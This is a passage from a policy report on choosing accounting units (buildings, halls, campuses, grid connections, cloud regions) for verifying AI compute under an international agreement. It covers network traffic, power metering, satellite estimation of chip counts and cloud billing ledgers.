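| Same rack | 1 |
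| Different racks in one AI zone | 7 times |
| Different AI zones in one building | 15 times |
| Different buildings | 30 times |

Si, Balaji and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to longer cables and the delay added by each extra switch a message passes through (*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, 2025). Crossing the wall doubles the delay, so the wall is a real boundary on this measure.

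In Meta's network, however, bandwidth is no more limited between buildings than between zones. The over-subscription ratio is 1:2.8 in both cases, meaning the links can carry one unit of data for every 2.8 units the GPUs could try to send at once. A job that can spread over two zones in one building would therefore have the same bandwidth across two buildings, as long as it can tolerate the extra delay.

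Training can run across buildings if engineers divide the work carefully. In their full-scale test, Salpekar and colleagues used about 98,000 GPUs in four buildings to train twelve replicas of a model, each a complete copy spread over 8,192 GPUs. The GPUs in a replica constantly exchange partial results, so Meta keeps each replica inside one zone or building. After each step of about 20 seconds, the replicas average their gradients (the corrections to the model's parameters) across buildings.

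If Meta divided the replicas evenly, each building held three replicas, or 24,576 GPUs. That is almost exactly the size of the clusters it designed in 2023 to fill one building. The building still works as a boundary for a replica, but the training run now spans more than one building.

Keeping a separate account for each building can hide a training run that reaches a compute threshold. Each GPU in the test performed about 450 trillion operations per second, so the whole cluster would take 26 days to reach 10^26 operations. By then, each of the four buildings would have recorded only 2.5 × 10^25. Even if all four accounts were accurate, none would show that the run had reached the threshold unless the operator had to identify the run in each account and add up the shares.

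Putting a gateway on every wall would be an expensive solution. Salpekar and colleagues say the model has several trillion parameters. If it has three trillion and each gradient takes two bytes, then each of twelve replicas passing gradients around a ring sends about 11 TB per step. If the ring leaves each building once, about 550 GB crosses each wall every second. Under Cankaya and colleagues' assumptions for inference, the same building would send out about 10 GB of answers per second.

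Gradient traffic is therefore about 55 times the inference traffic. This gap is much smaller than the thousandfold one for a pod, because a building holds far more chips but still sends out only one stream of gradients. Storing a year of gradients from four buildings would still take about 69,000 PB of disks and cost around €1.2 billion. An operator could avoid much of this storage by keeping enough information to reproduce the traffic on request, which Cankaya allows, but only if the training run gives identical results when repeated.

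Repairs send even more data between buildings. When a replica recovers from a failure, it copies the current model from a healthy replica, which may be in another building. A verifier that treated a complete model leaving a building as suspicious would get false alarms during ordinary maintenance.

Salpekar and colleagues ran their full-scale test only once, and briefly. The evidence for the network layout doesn't depend on that test, since Si and colleagues describe the same layout. The ratio may not last, though. Si and colleagues report a ratio of 1:7 between zones in the network for Llama 3, an earlier Meta model. For the newer Prometheus cluster, Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives a typical ratio of about 1:4.5 between the networks in its buildings and the layer that joins them. These figures describe slightly different parts of the network, but they show that the same wall can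 restrict data more in one design than in another.

One version of the Prometheus design would make monitoring easier. Each of five buildings has an "edge pod" that connects its GPUs to the shared layer, so inspectors would know where training traffic leaves the building and could count the cables there. In the earlier mesh, they would have to trace the links between every pair of buildings.

An agreement can use one boundary for counting chips and another for accounting for the work they do. The parties can count chips in each building, since walls and doors help most with counting, and draw up the time balance for the whole group of buildings that share a training network. Gateways would then go on the links between that group and the outside world. The fibers between the buildings would be inside the boundary, so inspectors would have to watch the fiber route as carefully as the doors.

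### Leased halls and shared buildings

The company that runs the chips doesn't always own the building that houses them. Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, consists of ordinary data centers, weatherproof tents and leased space. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, Meta owns and uses the chips, but the data center companies QTS and Vantage own some of the buildings.

Meta would be the operator in all of them, and should make the declaration. But a landlord usually controls the doors, the loading dock and the power supply, and may control the room where outside cables enter. An agreement that binds only the operator could leave inspectors unable to enter a building they have the right to inspect. The lease or national law has to give inspectors access, and the landlord should keep its own delivery and power records, which are useful evidence because the operator didn't write them.

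The opposite case is a building with several operators. Suppose company A runs 37,500 chips in three halls and company B runs 12,500 in the fourth. If 2,000 chips move from A to B without any paperwork, a single account for the building still balances at 50,000 chips, but separate accounts would show A 2,000 short and B 2,000 over. Each operator in a shared building therefore needs its own account, and the hall is the natural boundary if it has a lockable door and its own network connection.

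The companies' data must be separated in the same way. If one gateway hashed packets from both companies together, neither company could reproduce the hash without seeing the other's data. Each company's links should therefore have their own gateways, placed before the traffic mixes. Cankaya and colleagues already expect operators to divide the work among many devices, possibly one for each pod, so this shouldn't require a new design.

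A tenant with no AI chips, such as a bank running ordinary servers in the next hall, may object to foreign inspectors, but the inspectors still need some assurance that its hall contains no AI hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests that sensitive facilities could have more automated verification and less physical access for foreign inspectors. For the bank, that might mean an initial inspection followed by cameras on the door. If too many tenants refuse, the operator may have to move its AI chips to a separate building.

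### Halls that fill in stages

Operators often start using part of a site before the rest is finished. Epoch AI estimates that Prometheus had 76 MW of computing power in October 2025, 368 MW in January 2026 and 471 MW by the end of August, and expects it to have more than 1,000 MW by mid-2028. Capacity rises in uneven steps because each tent adds about 26 MW and each Vantage building about 64 MW, based on Epoch AI's figures.

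Outside evidence can help date these steps. In August 2026, infrared drone video showed bright roof vents on four of the six tents beside a gas power plant, and the plant was running at 69% of its capacity. Epoch AI concluded that four tents were operating. Such evidence is a good check on a declared opening date, but it can't show how many chips have arrived, because chips awaiting installation give off no heat.

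An account should open when the first chip enters a hall, rather than when the hall starts operating. The boundary is weakest at that point because builders come and go and some doors and cable routes are unfinished. If one hall is ready while its neighbors are still under construction, inspectors can treat it as a separate unit, then merge the halls into one building account when the outer wall is secure.

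The gateway should be working before the operator switches on the first rack. The draft treaty has a suitable rule for any delay. It requires chips to stay off where the available methods can't give enough assurance, and inspectors or another approved method must continually confirm that they are off. Chips in an unfinished hall would then appear in the inventory, and their hours would count as verified idle time.

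The time balance also has to use the date of each delivery. Suppose a hall receives 12,000 chips in four equal batches, one at the start of each week, and switches on each batch as it arrives. The chips provide about 5.0 million chip-hours over the four weeks. A verifier who multiplied the final count by the full four weeks would get about 8.1 million, and would ask the operator to explain 3 million chip-hours from before the chips arrived. That is as large as the unexplained remainder in the earlier example, which involved a cluster with eight times as many chips.

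## Using campuses and their grid connections as the unit

States can photograph a campus from orbit without permission. A site that draws a gigawatt (1,000 MW) uses as much power as a small city and needs cooling equipment to match, so a rival state can find it and estimate its size even if the operator declares nothing. The smaller units lack this advantage. Inspectors who want to enter a data hall, for example, need permission from the operator and sometimes the landlord.

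Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: rectangular cooling units with fans on top, placed around the building or on its roof; rows of backup generators beside it; and a substation connecting it to the grid. Cooling is the most useful of the three because, as *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out, the massive chillers that keep billions of dollars of equipment from overheating are hard to hide.

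Analysts can start looking for a campus with very little information. Epoch AI's analysts had read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They found a large area of freshly cleared land in a satellite image of the county, zoomed in on the buildings, and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. Sentinel-2 satellite images are free, and they are taken often enough to date land clearing and construction. To count fans, analysts need sharper commercial images, with 30 cm or less per pixel.

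Permits and utility records fill some of the gaps. In the US, operators normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists the number of generators and their capacity. Utilities keep records of requests for grid power. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of two AI sites in and around Memphis, Tennessee, cites a May 2025 utility document showing that the first site was receiving 150 MW, with another 150 MW requested. Other countries may publish fewer permits, but images can still be used to estimate capacity there. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 170 MW of computing power at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from images, company statements and a model of the cooling equipment.

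Outside evidence can also contradict an operator's claims. When Elon Musk announced that the second Memphis site, Colossus 2, had reached 1 GW, Epoch AI's researchers published a satellite image suggesting that it had only 350 MW of cooling capacity, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Under an agreement that limits computing, an operator would be more likely to understate a site's capacity than exaggerate it. Satellite images would then show more cooling than the declared chips need.

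### Estimating chips from cooling equipment

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the size of the cooling plant indicates how much computing hardware a site can run. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity closely follows the number and size of the fans. From there, the estimate takes two steps:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

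chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × server and IT overhead)

IT power is the electricity used by the computing hardware alone. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The server and IT overhead covers the processors, memory and network equipment that support the AI chips. To get the power of the whole facility, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by a further factor, usually 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for others.

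The model has done well where Epoch AI could check it. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. Where they had other reference figures, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned it with the reference data. Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

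Colossus 2 shows how company documents can improve the method's estimates. SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), owns the chips there and shares their use with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's IT power at 946 MW as of August 2026. If that figure were based on cooling alone, Epoch AI's usual error of up to a factor of 1.4 would give a range of about 680 to 1,320 MW.

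A SpaceX financial filing gives more specific figures: 110,000 chips with 210 MW, another 110,000 with 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 chips with over 400 MW. That makes at least 440,000 chips at about 1.9 kW each. Epoch AI takes the power figures to cover only the AI servers and adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the total to 946 MW, or 2.15 kW per chip.

Cleanview says that Colossus 2 houses roughly 550,000 chips, the number that 3DTested says the company advertised. At 2.15 kW per chip, the cooling estimate's error range is about 310,000 to 620,000 chips. That range includes both 550,000 and the other count, which is 110,000 lower, so a verifier with only satellite images couldn't tell which was right.

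Analysts can also disagree about when a campus reached a given capacity. Epoch AI found that Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, was the first to reach 1 GW, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. To settle such disputes, rival states would need to be able to repeat each other's estimates. SemiAnalysis sells its model privately. Epoch AI publishes its methodology, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the methodology doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the satellite images.

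Sites can also expand quickly between satellite images. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 rose from 490 MW on April 6, 2026, to 946 MW on June 15. If the added power all went to new chips, the site gained about 220,000 of them in ten weeks. A verifier who bought one good image per quarter could miss most of such an expansion until it was complete. Baker and colleagues class satellite images among the less robust supplements to other kinds of verification. That seems right for counting, but images are much more valuable for finding large undeclared sites.

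### What 1% of a gigawatt is worth

To do better than a factor of 1.4, the verifier needs a meter, and the operator or the utility has to give access to it. A common rule of thumb converts the reading into chips by allowing 2 kW per chip, including cooling:

1,000,000 kW ÷ 2 kW per chip = 500,000 chips

A 1% error in metering a 1 GW campus is 10 MW, enough to power 5,000 chips. At the rate assumed in the earlier examples (10^15 operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation), those chips could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in 58 days. A site account that was otherwise perfect could therefore miss six such runs a year.

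Measuring a campus's power more accurately doesn't correct an error in the assumed power per chip. A verifier who assumes 2 kW per chip will estimate that a gigawatt supports 500,000 chips. If the chips really use 2.1 kW each, it supports 476,000, so the estimate is 24,000 too high. The error is larger at Colossus 2. Multiplying 2.15 kW per chip by Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.4 gives 3.0 kW with cooling, so a gigawatt would support only about 330,000 chips of this kind, and the 2 kW rule of thumb overstates the number by half.

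A verifier that wants an upper limit on the number of chips a site could run should assume the lowest plausible power per chip, since overstating the count is the safer mistake. To check a declaration of particular chips, it should instead use their measured power, because an inflated limit could hide a large shortfall.

### Why power limits computing but doesn't measure it

The amount of computing a site can do is limited by its power supply and depends on its chips. Epoch AI compares sites in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA's older H100 chips that would match a site's peak rate for 8-bit operations. The table adds figures from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, and the last column divides each site's H100-equivalents by its power.

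| Site | Chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, August 2026 | NVIDIA B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | several generations of TPU | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Google Omaha, projected for late 2028 | several generations of TPU | 395 MW | 904,000 | 2,290 |
| Huawei Horinger, November 2026 | Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

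Horinger has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but 7% of its computing capacity. At Omaha, power is projected to rise by two-thirds and computing capacity by a factor of 4.5, mostly because newer chips do more computing per watt. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a fixed limit in megawatts would allow about two and a half times as much computing after two years.

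Chips also use power when they are doing almost nothing. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, monitored 756 GPUs at a university for 31 days. They call a GPU "execution-idle" when a program is loaded on it but shows almost no activity. In longer jobs, this state took up about 19% of the GPUs' loaded time and 10.7% of the energy. One GPU model drew around 110 watts while execution-idle, compared with about 35 watts when no program was loaded. When the researchers left a loaded GPU inactive for 34 minutes, its power never dropped to the lower level.

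The share was much higher when GPUs were answering users' requests, because requests arrive in bursts and the model has to stay loaded between them. Execution-idle took 48% of the energy in the university's own serving jobs, and between 7% and 65% in replays of request patterns from commercial services. These percentages may not hold at a frontier lab, because only 32 of the 756 GPUs were H100s or B200s and the replays used one small model on one type of GPU. But execution-idle appeared on all six types of GPU in the study, so it may occur in large clusters too.

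In one experiment, the researchers served the same stream of requests twice, first spread evenly over eight GPUs and then concentrated on fewer. Concentrating the work cut energy use to 56% of what the even spread used, while average utilisation hardly changed. A verifier who inferred work from energy would have concluded that the GPUs did little more than half as much work the second time.

Training has idle periods too. When several sites train a model together, the faster ones wait for the slowest, and their GPUs still draw roughly 25–35% of peak power while waiting (Mehboob and Zink, 2026, *PowerScale*). If the chips in a hall use 100 MW at full load, a meter reading of 30 MW could mean that all of them are waiting and doing no computing, or that 30% are running at full load while the rest are unplugged.

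Dividing average power by rated power also gives a poor count of chips. Over the month, the university's 756 GPUs used only 41.6% of the energy they would have used at rated power, so a verifier using this method would have counted about 310.

The power used for cooling changes with the weather. Suppose a campus has a steady computing load of 800 MW, and cooling and other overheads add 15% on a cold day and 25% on a hot one. The site meter would read 920 MW on the cold day and 1,000 MW on the hot one. At 2 kW per chip, a verifier could mistake the 80 MW difference for 40,000 extra chips. The simplest remedy is a separate meter for the cooling plant. The verifier could also compare days with similar temperatures, but it would then have to wait longer to notice a change.

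Sites seldom run at full capacity. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, assumed that average load was between 48% and 70% of capacity at the 403 sites they studied, with 58% as their central case. Many of those sites run ordinary cloud services, so an AI campus may be busier. At 58%, a 1 GW site would have an average of 420 MW unused, so a small rise in its load would be weak evidence that new chips had arrived.

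Some operators install more hardware than their power supply could run at once, so the number of chips at these sites can't be inferred from the power supply and has to be counted directly. Mehboob and Zink explain that a training job then gets whatever power the site's other workloads leave over, which changes from hour to hour.

### Where the electrical boundary leaves the property

An electricity account needs every source of supply:

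site load = grid supply + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging − exports

Leaving out one term can make the result badly wrong. According to Cleanview, the first Memphis site, Colossus 1, has 300 MW of grid power, roughly 198 MW of gas turbines and about 120 MW of batteries. The grid power appears to come through two substations. A verifier who read only the meter at the first substation would see 150 MW of the roughly 500 MW that the site can draw from the grid and its turbines.

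Batteries distort monthly grid readings less than hourly ones because their charging and discharging nearly cancel out over a month, apart from losses. For a single hour, however, 120 MW of batteries could supply 60,000 chips at 2 kW each without adding anything to the grid reading. Alarms that rely on short-term changes in grid power would therefore also require a battery meter.

Colossus 2 is a harder case because it had no utility power when Cleanview described it in May 2026. All its electricity came from turbines at a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, over lines that cross the state border into Tennessee. An agreement that defined its unit as a grid connection would not have counted this site, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* calls the world's largest AI data center.

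An analyst who looked only at the computing site could also be misled about its power supply. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* notes that an image of the site showed neither a substation nor turbines. The Greater Memphis Chamber had said, accurately, that no turbines would go in Memphis, but the relevant air permits were in Mississippi, under a different regulator.

Those permits didn't describe the equipment in use, either. In March 2026, Mississippi's regulator approved 41 permanent generators totaling about 1.2 GW, but by mid-May the company had installed none of them. The site was running on about 1.3 GW of mobile turbines, which the regulator considers exempt from permits for up to a year. A verifier who added the permitted generators to those in the satellite images would have counted 2.5 GW, almost twice the real capacity.

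Even the number of turbines was uncertain. Groups that sued the company in April believed there were 33, the regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in images from mid-May. Some of the difference reflects new deliveries, but the groups' count was 13 below the regulator's. At an average of 22 MW, 13 turbines could supply about 290 MW, enough for more than 140,000 chips at 2 kW each.

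It makes more sense to draw the accounting unit around the computing halls and list the points that supply them, wherever those are. For Colossus 2, the list would include the Southaven plant, and the verifier would read a meter where the lines reach the halls. If the plant also supplied another site, each line would need its own meter, and each meter would belong to only one account.

The same rule deals with shared substations. Suppose one substation supplies an AI campus and a steelworks. If the steelworks closes for maintenance and its load drops by 100 MW, the campus operator could switch on 50,000 chips without changing the substation's total load. Meters on the separate lines would show both changes.

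### Keeping AI chips apart from other computing

A power meter can't distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones on the same line. Scher and Thiergart therefore encourage states to build AI data centers apart from other data centers and away from sensitive military installations. One of their reasons is privacy, since foreign inspectors could then monitor AI closely without going near a government's classified networks. Another is safety, because in an emergency the parties could shut down a site's AI chips by cutting its power without also cutting off unrelated services that people depend on.

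Separation would also make what Scher and Thiergart call power accounting more useful. The verifier calculates how much power the declared chips should draw and checks whether the meter shows a surplus that undeclared chips could explain. Scher and Thiergart warn that this is difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI and other computing. For example, if a 100 MW site has 20 MW of ordinary servers and the verifier's estimate for them is wrong by a quarter, the error is 5 MW, enough to power 2,500 AI chips at 2 kW each.

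Separating AI from other computing should cost little at a new gigawatt campus, because companies already build such sites mainly for AI. Changing existing mixed sites would be expensive. In Epoch AI's cost model, buildings, land and electrical work cost $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and servers and networks cost $26 billion. At those rates, a cloud company that had to move 10 MW of AI servers out of a mixed data center would need a new facility costing about $120 million. The servers would be worth about $260 million, so if they last five years, each week offline during the move would waste about $1 million of their value.

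Putting AI servers and other servers on separate sites would also add running costs. An operator whose AI servers peak at 10 MW and whose other servers peak at 30 MW might manage with a shared 35 MW supply if the two peaks rarely coincide, but two separate sites would need 40 MW in total. Customers who keep their data next to the AI chips would have to move it or send it over longer links.

A cheaper option for existing sites is to put the AI chips in their own hall with their own power line and meter. The verifier could then do the power accounting, and the operator could shut down the AI hall alone. Inspectors would still have to enter the shared site, so this wouldn't satisfy a government that keeps classified computers there. In either case, the general-purpose processors and storage that support the AI chips should stay with them, as they do in NVIDIA's pods, and the verifier would include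 their power in the expected total.

### How small a site can be

Outside observation becomes unreliable below about 100 MW. Epoch AI describes data centers below that size as a gap in its coverage and says that many of them together could add up to a significant amount of AI computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that detection may work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, which is a similar threshold because 50,000 chips need 100 MW at 2 kW each.

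They are much more pessimistic about spotting a site with 5,000 H100s. It would need about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and they estimate that hundreds of existing data centers have more power than that. Cooling equipment and power lines on this scale don't stand out.

Many important sites lie between these two sizes. Guidi and colleagues found that the median large American data center had a capacity of 36 MW, enough for 18,000 chips at 2 kW each. Some large buildings are also hard to assess. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips get hotter.

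Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. An intelligence agency with its own satellites would probably find more of it. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and covers the US more fully than other countries, so some of the missing capacity may be easy to find.

Still, a site can be too small to detect by observation but large enough to cross the thresholds in some of the rules in this report. A 50,000-chip site could complete a run of 10^25 operations in under six days, and an 18,000-chip, 36 MW site could do so in about 16. Satellite images would be a reasonable safeguard against an undeclared gigawatt campus, but they can't be used to enforce a threshold that a 36 MW site could cross so quickly.

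Smaller sites therefore need a declaration. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centers using more than 1 MW, enough for about 1,000 H100s, could be required to register, though this would cover thousands or tens of thousands of sites. They also propose tax incentives or help with infrastructure for universities and start-ups that move their chips into large data centers, which would leave inspectors with fewer small sites to check. A 10 MW threshold would cover far fewer sites, about 500 worldwide by a 2023 estimate they cite. The number has certainly grown since, but inspectors could realistically visit every site on a list of that length.

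## Using cloud regions and availability zones as the unit

An agreement could keep one account for each cloud region, or for each availability zone within it, instead of one for each data center. Amazon's cloud customers choose from 39 regions, not from individual data centers. *Amazon's hidden data centres* (SourceMaterial, 2025) reports, from leaked company records, that Amazon used 924 data centers in more than 50 countries in 2023. Industry estimates had ranged from 100 to 475. Inspectors could visit every site on a list of 500, but a list for Amazon alone would be nearly twice as long. Many of these sites may hold few AI chips or none, but the verifier would still have to find out which.

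### What the providers promise

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud all sell computing by region, but they define a region differently. In AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones*, a region has at least three zones, each with one or more data centers. Microsoft's *What are Azure regions?* allows a region to consist of a single data center. In Google Cloud's *Geography and regions*, a region has at least three zones in at least three data centers, except in Stockholm, Mexico, Osaka and Montreal, where three zones share one or two data centers.

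| | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zones in a region | three or more | several, or none | three or more |
| Data centers in a region | three or more | one or more | three or more, with four exceptions |
| Data centers in a zone | one or more | one or more | no number given |
| Distance between zones | many km, but within 100 km | several km, usually within 100 km | no figure for standard zones |
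| Delay between zones | under 10 milliseconds | target of about 2 milliseconds or less, round trip | "low-latency", no figure |

Cloud providers divide regions into zones to contain failures. AWS's *Availability Zones* explains that zones don't share generators or cooling equipment, so a fire or flood in one shouldn't stop another. The main purpose of a region is to keep delays short. Microsoft's *The building blocks of Azure* defines a region as a set of data centers within a "latency-defined perimeter". The timing formula used to locate chips allows up to 200 km of fiber for a round trip of 2 milliseconds. Any building that close could join the region, and the definition doesn't limit the number of buildings or how many chips they hold.

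### One name, several places

The same zone name can refer to different places for different customers. In its oldest regions, AWS assigned zone names separately for each account created before November 2025, so one customer's "us-east-1a" may be another's "us-east-1c". Microsoft still does this for every subscription. In an example from Microsoft's *What are availability zones?*, the same physical zone is zone 2 for one customer and zone 3 for another. If three customers each report 1,000 chips in "zone a", there could be 3,000 chips in one zone or 1,000 in each of three.

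Both companies provide a way around this. AWS also gives each zone a fixed ID, such as use1-az1, that refers to the same location in every account. Customers can now use this ID to order machines directly, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports Availability Zone ID across several EC2 APIs* (2025). Microsoft has a tool that translates a customer's zone numbers into physical zone identifiers. An agreement that mentions zones should use the physical identifiers.

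Even a fixed zone ID doesn't give an inspector an address, because AWS publishes only the state or country for each zone. The region it calls Northern Virginia has six zones in Virginia, and AWS lists a seventh, in Maryland, as coming in 2026. When a zone runs out of room, AWS may also hide it from new customers, so a verifier who opened an account to check the list of zones might see fewer than a long-standing customer does.

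A single cloud region can contain many data centers. SourceMaterial reports that Amazon used 16 data centers in Mumbai in 2024, while customers see three zones there. The leaked records list 50 data centers in Germany, nearly all in Frankfurt, while AWS lists three zones for the whole country.

Google's region names cause the most trouble for AI accounts, because some of its largest groups of AI chips are outside the place the region is named after. Google Cloud's *AI Zones* describes special zones with large numbers of GPUs and TPUs. The Dallas region's AI zone is in Austin, roughly 300 km away, and the Iowa region's is in Lincoln, Nebraska. Google Cloud's *TPU regions and zones* says that AI zones are typically within a "5ms radius" of standard ones, which is up to 500 km of fiber if the 5 ms is a round trip, or 1,000 km if it is one way.

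Some regions may have hardly any AI hardware. Google Cloud lists no GPUs in any of its zones in Bangkok or Johannesburg. This is a problem for comparisons such as the country table in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which uses cloud regions as one indicator of AI infrastructure. The table names the providers in each country but gives no quantities. A treaty that allowed each side ten regions would put almost no limit on AI compute, because it wouldn't restrict how much hardware each region could hold.

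### Who used how much

Still, the region has one big advantage over every smaller unit because the provider already keeps customer records at this level. Inspectors in a data hall can count chips, but they can't tell who rented them. The provider has to know this to bill its customers.

A cloud provider also has to know roughly where the work ran. Google sets some of its quotas by region, and every Azure region lies inside a "geography", such as the United States, that Microsoft treats as a fixed boundary for customers' data. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes similar controls for inference, including region-by-region access to AI models on Amazon Bedrock. Customers pay for these promises about location and sometimes need them to comply with the law, so providers have good reason to keep accurate records of where work ran.

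The records are also becoming easier to compare. FOCUS, an industry project, maintains a common format for cloud bills, the *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (2026), which has reached version 1.4. An earlier version (FOCUS, 2024) has columns for the billing account, billing period, availability zone and any reserved capacity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google staff sat on the project's steering committee, and Microsoft offers customers their usage data in this format. A verifier could probably adapt the format for chip-hours with little work.

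Suppose a customer rents 2,000 chips in each of five buildings for 30 days. Each building's account includes 1.44 million chip-hours for this customer, mixed in with everyone else's. The customer's bill for the region totals 7.2 million chip-hours, more than the 6.9 million needed for a training run of 10^25 operations in the earlier examples. Nobody could see this from the five building accounts, even if all five were perfect. Rules on remote access by foreign customers also depend on billing records.

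A billing account identifies whoever pays, and one company can have many accounts. The provider would have to group the accounts by owner before the totals were very useful.

### Two ledgers for the same chip-hours

The verifier therefore ends up with a hardware ledger, which lists the chips in each building and the hours they were available, and a customer ledger, which lists the hours the provider sold and to whom. Most chip-hours should appear in both ledgers.

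A hypothetical region with 20,000 chips in three buildings provides 14.4 million chip-hours over 30 days. An AI developer has reserved 7,500 chips for the whole month but leaves some unused. A reseller rents others and sells the time to its own customers, and the cloud provider trains its own model there.

| Entry, in millions of chip-hours | Available | Working | Billed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer, reserved and used | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
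| AI developer, reserved but unused | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Reseller | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Other customers | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Provider's own training | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Unsold time and repairs | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14.4 | 12.5 | 10.8 |

The three totals all differ, but each is correct. The customer ledger shows 3.6 million fewer chip-hours than the hardware ledger, though this gap doesn't mean that any chip-hours are missing.

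The provider's own training is the most serious gap. It uses 2.5 million chip-hours a month and produces no invoice, so a verifier who relied on bills would miss it. Three months at that rate would be enough for a training run of 10^25 operations. The simplest remedy is to require the provider to open a customer account for its own AI teams and record their hours as it does for other customers, even if it charges them nothing.

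Reserved capacity causes the opposite error, since the developer pays for 0.8 million chip-hours in which the chips do nothing. *Capacity Reservation Status*, part of the FOCUS billing format, requires each charge for a reservation to show whether the customer used the capacity. However, it doesn't identify machines that a customer starts and then leaves idle.

Resale can cause double counting in the customer ledger. The reseller bills its own customers for the same 2.4 million chip-hours that the provider billed to the reseller. If the verifier added both sets of invoices, the total would be 13.2 million chip-hours. The gap between the ledgers would shrink to 1.2 million, about the size of the unsold time and repairs, and the provider would appear to have done no training. The verifier should count hours only at the first sale and use the reseller's invoices to identify the final users.

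Customers who pay for a model's answers rather than for machines are usually billed in tokens, so the provider would also have to state how many chip-hours it took to produce those tokens. Some of this work can't be assigned to a single region. According to *Beyond Training*, Anthropic lets customers choose where it processes their requests, but the only choices are the US or "global".

With those corrections, the two ledgers should meet:

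available chip-hours = first-sale hours + provider's own hours + unsold and repair time + unexplained remainder

In the example, that is 10.8 + 2.5 + 1.1 = 14.4 million, with no remainder. This shows who had the chips but not what the chips did, so the time balance is still needed.

### Where the region fails

The region does badly as a container for hardware on the four tests for an accounting unit. The first test is whether someone can count what is inside. Nobody can do that for a region without a list of its buildings, and inspectors who had the list would count each building separately, so the regional figure would just be the sum of those counts.

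The region is also a poor unit for tracking hardware transfers, because it has no single perimeter around all its buildings. If a technician drives 500 chips from one Mumbai data center to another, the region's total doesn't change, even though the chips spend the journey outside any guarded boundary. Amazon's data centers have many entrances to watch, and Amazon doesn't control all of them. Bloomberg's *Amazon Data Center Tally Tops 900 Amid AI Frenzy, Documents Show* (2025) reports that about a fifth of Amazon's computing power was in rented space in hundreds of shared facilities. SourceMaterial counts 180 leasing partners.

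It is less clear whether regions are a good unit for accounting for transfers of work. The provider's records usefully show which customer used which region, but the physical links are harder to track. Each AWS zone connects to the internet through two transit centers, so a region with three zones has at most six, which is few enough to monitor. But AWS also has a private global network, which it says has nearly 20 million km of fiber, and a job can move between regions over links like these without touching the public internet.

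A region is most misleading on the stability test, because its name hardly ever changes while its contents do. Besides the Maryland zone and Google's distant AI zones, AWS extends regions with "Local Zones" in other cities and installs its own equipment in customers' buildings (Outposts). An agreement defined only by "the Northern Virginia region" would cover whatever Amazon chose to put there.

Reporting hardware by region easily passes the disclosure test, because competitors could learn very little about any one building from a single chip total for the whole region. The customer ledger is more sensitive, because it would show how much computing each AI developer rents, possibly from a rival. The provider could give the verifier code numbers instead of names and identify a customer only when its total crossed an agreed threshold.

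A zone is a slightly better unit than a region because it is smaller and may have a fixed ID. But zones in Mumbai average more than five data centers each, so the zone fails the same tests. Either one works much better as the unit for the customer ledger, with a separate hardware account for each building inside it.

### Tying a region to its buildings

Some of the necessary disclosure already exists for another purpose. Google's customers want proof that its data centers meet international standards, and the auditor's certificates list the sites. The certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2026) reissued in January lists about 140 data centers by town. It also defines three types of site: data centers that Google owns, data centers that it operates in a vendor's building, and small versions of the second type.

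The certificate shows that a global operator can list its sites without revealing much, but it falls well short of an inventory because it has no street addresses, chip counts or region names. It lists a data center in Omaha, just across the river from Google's Iowa region in Council Bluffs, but nothing in it links the two. It also lists only two data centers in Council Bluffs, although Google has four standard zones there and says a region needs at least three data centers. Either the auditor counts several buildings as one data center, or the list leaves some out.

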